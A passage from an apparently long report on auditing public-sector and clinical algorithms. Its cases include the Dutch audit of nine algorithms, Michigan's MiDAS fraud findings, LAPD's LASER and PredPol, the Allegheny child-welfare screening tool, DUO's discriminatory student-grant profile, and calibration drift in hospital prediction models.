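Parliament had more success. The department's top official gave the first public figures on the model's savings in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee. But an agency can't disclose data it doesn't have. The department's fairness analysis could fully measure possible discrimination only by age, because the department had too little data on other protected characteristics. A spokesperson told Trendall that "real people always make the final call" and that safeguards protect genuine claimants.

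### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

An audit office can choose its own cases instead of waiting for a scandal. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers one algorithm from each of nine organisations, all in use at the time. The Court looked for algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a range of policy areas and a mix of simple and complex algorithms.

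The government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Court wrote one in 2021 after consulting many public bodies. This framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, change management and logging. It addresses ethical questions in all four areas. The auditors compared each algorithm with the framework, using new information and the results of an earlier study.

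Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements: one that decides whether drivers are medically fit, one that matches traffic fines to registration numbers, and one that checks benefit payments.

The police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data failed on several counts. The police used a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely, but did not check it for bias. The other two had outsourced developing and managing their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm assessed passport photo quality correctly, and had not examined the consequences for data protection. An auditor later checking whether the software had rejected more photos of dark-skinned applicants would probably have to start with the supplier.

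The remaining three failures concerned IT controls at the agencies that handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses. Six of the nine audited organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Court was concerned that an unauthorised person could corrupt or lose data. This gap also weakens later investigations, because nobody can say who might have altered the surviving records.

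The state secretary for digitisation acted immediately and said she would work with the organisations to fix the problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed at odds with her intentions. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. After the state pension agency stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

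The Court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so its finding that six out of nine failed can't be used as a failure rate for the Dutch government as a whole. A failed requirement also doesn't prove harm. The police had no test for bias, so the audit could establish that a safeguard was missing but not whether the forecasts were biased.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, searched unemployment claims for discrepancies. From October 2013 to August 2015, it often decided without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud, and the penalty could be four times the overpayment. The state later reopened the files, so figures exist for how many of the fraud findings were upheld.

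The best-known figure comes from the first round of that work. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and was wrong in 93% of those re-examined by then. The final results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were less extreme and cover 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

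| How the state made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | About 70% |

The comparison suggests that human involvement helped, though the computer may also have referred a different kind of case to investigators. The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain. Three months earlier, the state had counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, and the final announcement doesn't explain the lower number. In a later lawsuit against the system's contractors, the judge noted that the parties used the term "auto-adjudication" inconsistently.

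A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, so it had an interest in presenting them this way. Still, overpayment and fraud are separate questions, and the headline figure of 93% concerns only fraud.

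*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, states that reviewers examining the files had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging turns this into $300 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

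To find out what such a person earned each week, the reviewers needed pay records from the employer, and employers were often slow to cooperate. The agency's policy was to reverse the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. This was fair, because the US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging and a claimant shouldn't have to disprove an accusation based on it. But missing records therefore partly determined the result. The agency reversed about 4,950 findings because it had no weekly breakdown. If weekly records had confirmed every one of those findings, which is very unlikely, the reversal rate would have been only 13%.

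In another 7.5% of the reversals, the agency had the information that cleared the claimant, but had received it only after making the decision. In those cases the software may have worked as designed on the data available. A reviewer can identify these cases only if the file records when each document arrived.

The review did not establish why the system had made so many errors. Government Technology describes a claimant who had accurately reported quitting his job less than two months before MiDAS went live. The system still accused him of fraud, and an agency representative conceded at a hearing that the claimant had not committed any. The official handling the problems declined to say whether the system was faulty or the state had used it improperly. Michigan's auditor general also audited MiDAS, and the agency replied that it generally agreed with the findings (FOX 17, 2016).

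Court papers contained evidence of the system's purpose that the case files lacked. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes a contractor's recommendation to automate decisions to "reverse the Agency culture". The contractor thought staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such findings too harsh on claimants. The recommendation is good evidence of what the contractor wanted, but not of why the agency went ahead. The claimants also alleged that another contractor had built a bias towards finding fraud into the software. The court did not decide whether this was true, because the ruling concerned whether the claimants could sue as a class.

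### Courts and unexplained decisions

An inquiry that cannot find out how an agency reached a decision has to leave the question open, but a court can still rule against whichever side had the burden of proof.

When claimants in Michigan went bankrupt, the unemployment agency argued that its fraud findings were final and that the debts should therefore survive the bankruptcy. In one case described by Gerdes, the agency did not identify the examiner who had made the finding, and the examiner did not testify. The record did not show whether the examiner had considered the claimant's answers, how they had weighed the evidence or what standard of proof they had used. The judge refused to treat the finding as binding, and did not need to decide whether the examiner had done a careful job.

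Missing explanations don't always count against the agency. In a separate case, an administrative law judge criticised the agency for accusing a claimant of a false statement without identifying the statement. An appeals body reversed the decision because the judge had exceeded his authority.

In the US state of Arkansas, a formula called RUGS sharply cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* recounts that nobody could explain to one recipient why their hours had fallen. State officials resisted calls to drop the formula, and the state abandoned it three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. A ruling like this ends the use of a formula, but finding out how many hours it wrongly took away still requires reassessing each person.

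### Inconsistent police data in Los Angeles

Investigators in Los Angeles had good access to staff and databases but still could not reach a verdict. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) mainly examined two programmes. Operation LASER directed patrols to places with gun violence and listed "Chronic Offenders", whom analysts were supposed to rank by points, such as five for gang membership and one for each "quality police contact". PredPol, a commercial program, predicted where vehicle crime would occur in the next 12 hours.

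The inspector general asked for all documents on how the programmes worked. The department supplied some slide presentations and two other documents, both about choosing and following up Chronic Offenders. Neither document defined a "quality" contact or a violent crime, or explained how to decide whether someone belonged to a gang.

The inspector general's staff therefore visited eight of the city's police districts, which the department calls Areas. Five had picked people from officers' informal referrals. Three of those five still calculated points, because they needed them to enter the person in the database. Someone who read only the database would have concluded that the Areas had picked these people based on their points. Two Areas didn't use the points system.

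The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had no points. A checkbox marked each person as active or inactive, but staff had not recorded when they changed it, so nobody could work out how long a person had been on the list. The form also had no field for race or gender. The inspector general used other records to find that the active list was 53% Hispanic and 31% Black, while people arrested for violent crime were 49% Hispanic and 34% Black. This comparison is some evidence against a large racial skew relative to arrests, but it can't detect a bias that also affected the arrests.

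The programme's effects on people were even harder to establish. The inspector general classified 2,250 database entries about stops, arrests, letters and other events, but for about half of them could not tell whether they were related to LASER. An officer might have recorded an arrest that happened because the person was on the list, or one that would have happened anyway.

For PredPol, two systems gave conflicting figures for how long officers had spent in the predicted locations. The first recorded 3,877 hours for the Devonshire Area in 2018, and the second recorded 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. The first system relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and another update when they left, which they could easily forget. The second used the location of the police car, so it could count cars that were merely at the station, because some predicted locations contained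 police buildings. The inspector general gave up on a more detailed comparison of patrol time and crime.

LASER's patrol data had a similar fault. Up to a third of the recorded hours probably came from cars parked at three police buildings inside the target zones. After the inspector general removed the parked cars' hours in those zones from the data, in seven Areas violent crime trends were better in the LASER zones than elsewhere, and in six they were the same or worse. The report cautions against strong conclusions about either programme's effect on crime. An earlier experiment had found that patrols guided by PredPol reduced crime, but the inspector general could not determine whether everyday use had the same effect.

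The department acknowledged the issues. It said that it had offered the programmes to the Areas as a set of tools, that many Areas had adapted them to their own needs, and that it was already working on better tracking. It later ended LASER, and its chief spokesman told reporters that the data were "inconsistent", according to Government Technology. PredPol stayed in use longer. In October 2019, the president of the police commission asked the inspector general to keep monitoring it, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

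### Selected cases, unreliable memories and missing files

Most of these systems were investigated because someone already suspected harm. They are probably worse than the average government system, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often such systems fail. Studies that collect cases also have unrepresentative samples. Redden and colleagues concentrated on information that was easy to find, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* chose its 40 campaigns partly for the amount of public material about them. It also notes that organisations may have abandoned systems for reasons they never made public. A random sample would be better, but registers are too incomplete to draw one from.

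Harm can also go unnoticed when auditors wait for complaints. None of the 62,784 Michigan cases in the final review had gone to appeal, yet the state reversed about 70% of the findings. Many claimants may never have known they could object. Gerdes explains that the agency usually sent its accusations to an online account, often long after the person had stopped receiving benefits and no longer had a reason to check it. An auditor who finds few appeals should ask how people would have learned of the decision.

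Witnesses interviewed by an inquiry already know how events turned out, which can change what they remember and what they choose to tell. Some may fear damage to their careers or more serious consequences. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the Robodebt inquiry's final chapter recommended investigations by the federal police and other bodies, and it was sealed from the public for nearly two and a half years. An email from the time is usually better evidence than a recollection, but there may not be one. One former department head testified that ministers' expectations had discouraged clear written briefs on sensitive subjects.

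An investigator who finds no record of a test can't conclude that nobody ran one. But a test usually leaves other traces, such as test data, a consultant's invoice or a change to the settings soon afterwards. If these are missing too, it is much more likely that no test took place.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General looked closely at 101 people on the active list and received no bulletins, the information sheets meant for patrol officers, for 42 of them. The department had no rule on how long to keep bulletins, so officers may have seen some that no longer existed. By contrast, the Area where LASER began produced four bulletins but told the inspector general that officers had never received them. In 79 database entries, staff used what looked like stock wording to report that officers had tried and failed to find someone, which made it impossible to tell from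 the wording how long officers had searched, or whether they had searched at all.

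## Re-running old decisions from stored data and models

If the old system survives, an auditor can find out how it behaved by replaying it, rather than relying on paperwork and memories. A replay runs the old version on the inputs it received at the time, to reproduce its past outputs or to see how they change when an input changes. Replays are easy to get wrong because a system given slightly wrong inputs still produces scores that look normal.

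### The steps of a replay

Suppose the benefits office from the first section sent a claim to an investigator on 1 April 2021, and the claimant now wants to know why. The auditor first recovers the version of the system the office used that day. For a points system, this may be a single page of weights and cut-offs. For a machine-learning model, it includes the file of learned parameters, the code that turns a claimant's records into numbers, the software libraries it uses, and the threshold for an investigation.

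The auditor then rebuilds every input as it stood on 1 April, runs the system and compares the result with the score in the office's log. One match proves little, so the auditor repeats this for many claims. Exact scores make a better test than categories, because even a wrong formula will put many claims in the right category. If some scores don't match, the pattern of mismatches may show why. If the mismatches all fall after 12 June, the office probably changed the system around then. If they occur only in claims that include a partner's income, either the auditor has rebuilt that field wrongly or the live system was reading it wrongly.

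Once the replay reproduces the stored scores, the auditor can vary one input at a time. If the claim scored 0.64 against a cut-off of 0.6, and changing only the postcode lowers the score to 0.58, the office would not have flagged the same claim from that other postcode. This method can miss inputs that are each enough to trigger a flag. If a claim has both a recent move and an irregular income, and either is enough, changing only one leaves the flag in place, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The result also concerns only the score, and a caseworker might have sent an investigator even without a flag.

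### Rebuilding what the system saw

Rebuilding the inputs is usually the hardest step, because many databases overwrite old values. Even a database that keeps a history can return the wrong value, because the date a fact became true can differ from the date the office recorded it. Suppose a claimant's pay rose on 1 March but the office entered the rise on 20 April. An auditor who looks up the claimant's income for 1 April gets the higher figure, although the system used the lower one. To rebuild the input, the auditor has to select records by the date of entry.

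Late information distorts a replay most when it results from the decision being replayed. Suppose the investigator found an overpayment in May and the office recorded it in a field for previous overpayments. If the system uses that field, the replay will give higher scores to the people investigators later found to have been overpaid, making the system appear more accurate than it was. An auditor can look for this leak by checking for entry dates later than the decision. Another warning sign is a replay that predicts outcomes better than the stored scores did for the same claims.

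Even a perfect history of the database doesn't record what the system received, because a live query can fail, time out or return the wrong value without changing the database. The auditor can discover these failures only if the operator also stored the live system's inputs or outputs.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such a failure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation, or "screen it in". Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by summarising hundreds of data items from public records.

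For each child in a report, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further report. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. Because the label depends only on the placement score, a family could have a displayed score of 20 and not get the label. To reproduce the label, an auditor needs the separate scores as well as the one on the screen.

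Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries had been giving the tool zeros for some counts and yes-or-no indicators that should have had other values. These errors are hard to spot in a log because zero is also the correct value for a family with no history. When the researchers later recalculated the inputs, they found that mismatches also occurred because the roles of the adults in a case can change. For example, the person listed as the alleged perpetrator at the time of the call may not be the person listed now.

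The researchers compared the score workers had seen with the score the tool should have shown. The two were usually equal or close. After excluding calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation, they were left with 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They could not reproduce the fault, so for the period before the launch they could calculate only the correct scores, not the faulty ones the tool would have displayed.

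Call workers responded to the tool by changing which reports they screened in, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among cases whose recalculated placement score was at least 18, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

The workers did not rely on the displayed score alone, however. They screened in 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that received the label by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be sent for investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

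De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, and that they had done the job before the tool existed. Workers who joined later might rely on the tool more. The workers may also have made these decisions without noticing a fault, by reading the family's history in the records and judging the case on that.

But the recalculated score may contain later information, which could make the workers look more perceptive than they were. When a worker screens in a report, the investigation may identify a different perpetrator, which may raise the recalculated score. It then looks as if the tool had underestimated the risk and the worker had corrected it. The researchers expect the role changes to have affected scores less than the false zeros did, which is plausible. A stricter test would use only cases where the false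 zeros explain the whole difference.

Outcomes after the investigations give some further support for the workers' judgement. Among investigations with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The researchers also found no sign that the tool had widened racial gaps. The screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

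An auditor with only the recalculated scores could have blamed the wrong people. A worker who closed a case with a recalculated score of 19 would seem to have ignored a clear warning, but the screen may have shown an 8. An operator can easily prevent this mistake by saving each score it displays.

### The Dutch student-grant rule

Replay is much easier when the system is a short rule that somebody has published in full. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency, DUO, used such a rule to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while actually living with their parents. The difference could be about €2,000 a year. The rule scored more than 350,000 students. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

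Risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students received more points if they were young or lived close to their parents. The adjustment of up to 30 points depended on discrepancies in the recorded ages and on how long the student had lived away from home. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, and 80 or more as very high.

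Anyone can use the published values to vary one input at a time. The table starts with an 18-year-old at the lower vocational levels who lives 1.5 km from their parents, with an adjustment of zero.

| Change to the student | Calculation | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 95 | 114 | Very high |
| Attends university | 0.8 × 95 | 76 | High |
| Is 25 years old | 1.2 × 60 | 72 | High |
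| Lives 30 km from parents | 1.2 × 35 | 42 | Medium |
| Distance unknown | 1.2 × 0 | 0 | Unknown |

For this student, distance alone determines whether the rating is high risk. The last row also shows how a missing record could spoil a replay. If the parents' address has since disappeared from the database, a student who once scored 114 will now score zero. In 2014, the rule put 34,050 students in the "unknown" category, and DUO gave them low priority for checks.

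Investigators' descriptions can also be unreliable. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation commissioned by the education ministry, states that DUO scored age, education and distance separately and added up the scores. It doesn't mention multiplication or the adjustment. An auditor who programmed the rule from that description would get different scores and might mistake the discrepancy for an undocumented change to the system.

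#### Following students through the process

DUO's staff sorted students by score and did a desk study of those near the top, looking at things like housemates and the size of the home. They then chose which students to visit, and outside inspectors made about 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022.

PwC reconstructed the process for 2014 and for 2017 to 2022. For the first day of each month, it took everyone who received the grant for living away from home and linked them to any check that began within the next six months. The time limit made it more likely that the score on that date had led to the check. DUO supplied the scores and assembled the files from its own databases. PwC noticed that some of the data contradicted DUO's summary figures, and DUO sent corrections.

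PwC could not re-run the desk study. DUO's staff had a list of reasons for and against a home visit, but no complete list of what to look up and no instructions on how to weigh the facts. A few employees made all the important decisions, and colleagues checked each other's work only when they felt the need. PwC concluded that DUO's way of selecting students for home visits was not reproducible. A new reviewer could read the old files, but wouldn't necessarily look up the same things or give them the same weight.

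Random samples from 2014 and 2017 were a partial substitute. DUO had put all 615 sampled students through both the desk study and a home visit, whatever their score. Among students who turned out to be honest, the desk study had recommended a visit for 86% of those in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background, compared with 63% of those elsewhere. The sample is small, but it avoids the problem of selective labels.

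#### No analysis behind the rule

A replay can confirm that a system applied its rule correctly, but not that the rule was sensible. PwC looked for the reasoning in about 3,500 documents and interviewed 52 people, including current and former employees. It found no risk analysis that could have been the basis for the three criteria, and no formal validation by an expert inside or outside the government. The reasons for leaving certain students out of home visits had no documented basis either. PwC could not recover some of the underlying analyses because their archiving period had expired, so better evidence may once have existed.

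As far as PwC could establish, the profile was developed fairly informally. Officials from several agencies drew it up in a workshop, using their experience and the data DUO had. Investigators visited about 80 addresses in a 2010 pilot, and DUO refined the profile afterwards. The designers also asked themselves whether the result seemed logical.

Papers from February 2010 contain early evidence of a problem. They show that the selection consisted mainly of vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. A June 2010 draft of a handover document included a remark that abuse appeared to be more common among minority groups, but the remark was missing from a version circulated later that month. PwC could discover the removal only because both drafts had survived.

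In its own inquiry, DUO described the profile as simple and effective but conceded that its statistical basis needed improvement. The random samples offer only limited support for the claim that it was effective. According to *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), age and level of education did not predict abuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher professional education and at university, not for vocational students, to whom the rule gave the highest education factors.

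#### Imputing migration background

DUO did not record students' migration background, and PwC could not get individual data in time, so PwC estimated each student's background from their postcode. It looked up the share of residents with a migration background in the student's neighbourhood and split students into two groups, depending on whether that share was at least 40%. About a quarter of students lived in neighbourhoods that met this threshold.

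PwC then applied the "80% rule", a standard that US government bodies have used since 1978. The rule divides the majority group's selection rate by the minority group's and treats a result below 0.8 as a sign of disproportionate harm. The desk study failed this test in every year PwC examined. The automated score failed in 2014, 2017 and 2022. Moving the 40% line anywhere between 30% and 50% did not change the results.

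This kind of imputation tends to make a disparity look smaller, because each group includes many people who belong in the other. Suppose a rule flags 20% of students with a migration background and 10% of everyone else. The true ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, so the rule clearly fails. Now suppose students with a migration background make up half the students in one set of neighbourhoods and a quarter in the other. The rule will flag 15% of students in the first set and 12.5% in the second. The ratio is then 12.5/15, or 0.83, and the rule passes.

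Comparing neighbourhoods could also exaggerate the effect of migration background itself if staff chose students partly because of their neighbourhood. PwC had to assume that students resembled their neighbours, which is doubtful in a district with a large student residence.

A few months later, at DUO's request, Statistics Netherlands supplied better data on the origins of grant recipients, as aggregate figures for 2014, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent came from outside Europe. To protect privacy, it rounded the figures to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten.

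| Stage | With PwC's neighbourhood groups | With figures on students' origins |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | Failed the 80% rule in three of seven years | Students of non-European background rated high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin |
| Desk study | Failed in all seven years | Selected for a home visit about six times as often |
| Decision after the visit | Failed only in 2014 | Disparity appears to extend to the home-visit stage |

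The ministry cautions that the two investigations used different methods, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the better data. The table does suggest that the neighbourhood groups had hidden part of the problem. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* adds that among students with a low risk score, those of non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to be selected for a visit. The score alone can't easily explain that gap, so the desk study must have added to the disparity.

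The investigation found no sign that officials had deliberately selected these students, though prejudice among staff is one possible explanation. The instructions alone may have produced the disparity. For instance, staff did not send inspectors to student houses, where students without a migration background are more likely to live.

#### Searching for disparities without demographic data

Many auditors will never get figures like these, so Holstege and colleagues tested a method for finding unequal treatment without demographic data. They used DUO's data on 298,882 students, of whom 248,649 received the grant in 2014 and 50,233 in 2019. They analysed the two years separately because by 2019 new students in higher education no longer qualified for the grant.

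The method starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It keeps a split only if both parts are large enough. A search for differences may find some that are due to chance, so the researchers formed the clusters with 80% of the data, tested the differences on the other 20% and corrected for the number of tests. In simulations, these precautions prevented false findings of bias.

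The method produced three clusters for 2014, excluding students with an unknown risk. The researchers used the aggregate figures only afterwards, to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | At university, far from parents |
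| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | In higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | In vocational education, close to parents |

The 2019 data produced two clusters. In one, the rule rated 46% of students high risk, and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

Differences in the high-risk label were to be expected, because DUO's rule calculated the score almost entirely from education, age and distance, and the method grouped students by the same three characteristics. Large differences between the clusters mostly show that the rule worked as designed. The important result is that the cluster with the most high-risk students also had the most students of non-European background, and the researchers needed demographic data to discover that. Without such data, the method can only suggest which groups to investigate. Holstege and colleagues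 likewise present it as a starting point for human experts and say that it can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

#### Decisions that nobody could check again

The Dutch education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination in DUO's fraud detection. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, he said there was no indication that DUO had wrongly reclaimed money from students, but that PwC had not examined individual cases. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority later found the use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

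In October 2024, a court annulled one of DUO's decisions because the discriminatory selection had made the evidence from the home visit unlawful. The ministry expected to lose similar cases and decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023, affecting an estimated 10,000 students. Ministerie van OCW puts the cost of reversing the decisions at just over €47 million and reserves another €14 million for carrying out the work, though the full €61 million is often described as compensation.

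The ministry could not have learned which of these students had lived at their registered address by replaying the scores. DUO had no lawful evidence apart from the visits, and nobody can inspect a student's room years after the student has moved out. The ministry acknowledged that some people who had deliberately abused the grant would therefore also be repaid.

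## Comparing predictions with outcomes over many years

To find out whether predictions came true, an auditor compares the stored predictions with what later happened to the same people, because replaying a score does not show this. Most evidence from such comparisons comes from hospitals, where software estimates which patients will deteriorate, return after discharge or die. Hospitals usually learn what happened to patients the software did not flag, so selective labels cause less trouble there than in a benefits office.

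### Measuring ranking and calibration

In statistics, "discrimination" means how well a predictor ranks people by risk, not unfair treatment. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed the condition had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance.

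Suppose two patients with the condition scored 12 and 5, and three without it scored 8, 4 and 3. There are six ways to pair a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't. The patient with the condition has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Doubling every score wouldn't change which patient in each pair scores higher, so auditors can't use the AUC to tell whether scores are too high.

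Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The auditor adds up everyone's predicted probabilities to get the expected number of events, then divides by the number observed. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted too many events.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and its model predicts an average 10% risk of a complication. In the first year, 100 patients develop it. By the sixth year, better care has cut the rate to 5%, but the predictions still average 10%.

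| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Expected events | Events in year 1 | Events in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 500 | 4% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Higher risk | 500 | 16% | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The ratio of expected to observed events has risen from 1 to 2, while the AUC has barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.66. The hospital could repair the model by halving every prediction. Until it does, staff who review everyone with a predicted risk above 10% will review as many patients as before and find half as many complications. An auditor would miss this problem by checking only the AUC, but might recommend scrapping a model that still ranks patients about as well as before if the ratio were the only measure used.

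The auditor should calculate both measures separately for each year and version, because pooling distorts them, as it did the benefits office's rate of false alarms. Years 1 and 6 together give a ratio of 200/150, or 1.33. Pooling versions can also lower the AUC. Suppose version 1 gives every patient with the condition a score of 8 and everyone else a 4, while version 2 gives its patients 40 and 20 respectively. Each version ranks its own patients perfectly. But if each scored the same number of patients, the combined AUC is only 0.75, because healthy patients scored by version 2 rank above sick patients scored by version 1.

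### How unchanged models age

In several long studies, an unchanged model's calibration drifted while its ranking stayed about as accurate. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a 2016 model of severe tooth loss on later rounds of the same survey. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it had gone from predicting about the right number of cases to predicting 27% too many.

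*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* separates data drift from other changes over time. The average prediction of a frozen score can change only if its inputs change, so the rise in average predicted risk from about 8.6% in 2015 to 10.5% in 2023 measures data drift. The observed rate of attempts rose only to about 9.5%, and the remaining gap reflects either concept drift or a change in how the survey measured attempts. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86. No clinician was acting on these scores, which makes the drift easier to interpret than it would be in a hospital.

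Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, used 189,775 cases from one German hospital and 180,976 from another. They trained models on earlier years to predict delirium, acute kidney injury and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), then tested them on later years, up to 2021, as if the hospitals had deployed them. The AUC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. For kidney injury at the first hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury.

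The researchers took the sepsis and delirium outcomes from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, but identified kidney injury using clinical criteria. A change in coding habits could therefore explain the pattern. The rarity of sepsis and delirium could also explain it, since they affected only about 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 16% to 23% for kidney injury. The researchers, most of whom worked for the health software company Dedalus, judged that the shifts had not made the models less useful for clinical decisions. However, a simulation can't capture how staff would have reacted to live alerts.

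*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023, and all three lost both accuracy and calibration. The researchers recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. This kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. If a hospital maintains a model this way, a steady ratio of expected to observed events may result only from repeated corrections, so an auditor also needs the date of each correction.

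The repair a model needs depends on the type of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses an intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, which can be corrected by updating the baseline risk, from structural drift, where the weights on individual predictors have become wrong and the model needs refitting. In the registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between the earlier and later years, but many of the changes offset one another, so the model as a whole showed only level drift. An auditor who finds that one predictor no longer predicts the outcome as it did should therefore test the whole model before concluding that it has failed.

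### Changed definitions and coding habits

A hospital can also produce a ratio of 2 by changing how it counts the outcome. Sepsis is especially prone to this because it has several official definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital encounters without changing the model.

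| Definition | Main use | Cases | Share of encounters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 |

Suppose a hospital calibrated its predictions to Sepsis-3 and then switched to SEP-1 for its yearly check. The ratio of expected to observed cases would jump from 1 to about 2.5, and the AUC would rise from 0.89 to 0.94. The model would seem to have got better at ranking patients and much worse at estimating their risk, although neither the patients nor the scores had changed.

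Gradual changes in diagnosis coding can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. According to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, sepsis incidence rose 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 when researchers identified cases from clinical records, but fell 2.9% and 4.0% a year under two methods that relied on diagnosis codes. After nine years, a model that tracked the clinical trend perfectly would appear to predict at least 60% too many cases when judged against the codes.

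Patient files and diagnosis codes can disagree widely even within a single year. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* reports that reviewers who read patient files found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, while the rate based on diagnosis codes was 1.0% or 1.4%. To check whether a decline is real, an auditor can ask clinicians to apply one definition to a sample of files from an early year and a late one. This is slow, but it requires no access to the model.

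### The dispute over the Epic Sepsis Model

A disagreement about definitions was central to the best-known test of a predictive model deployed in hospitals. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses a formula with fixed weights to recalculate each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour.

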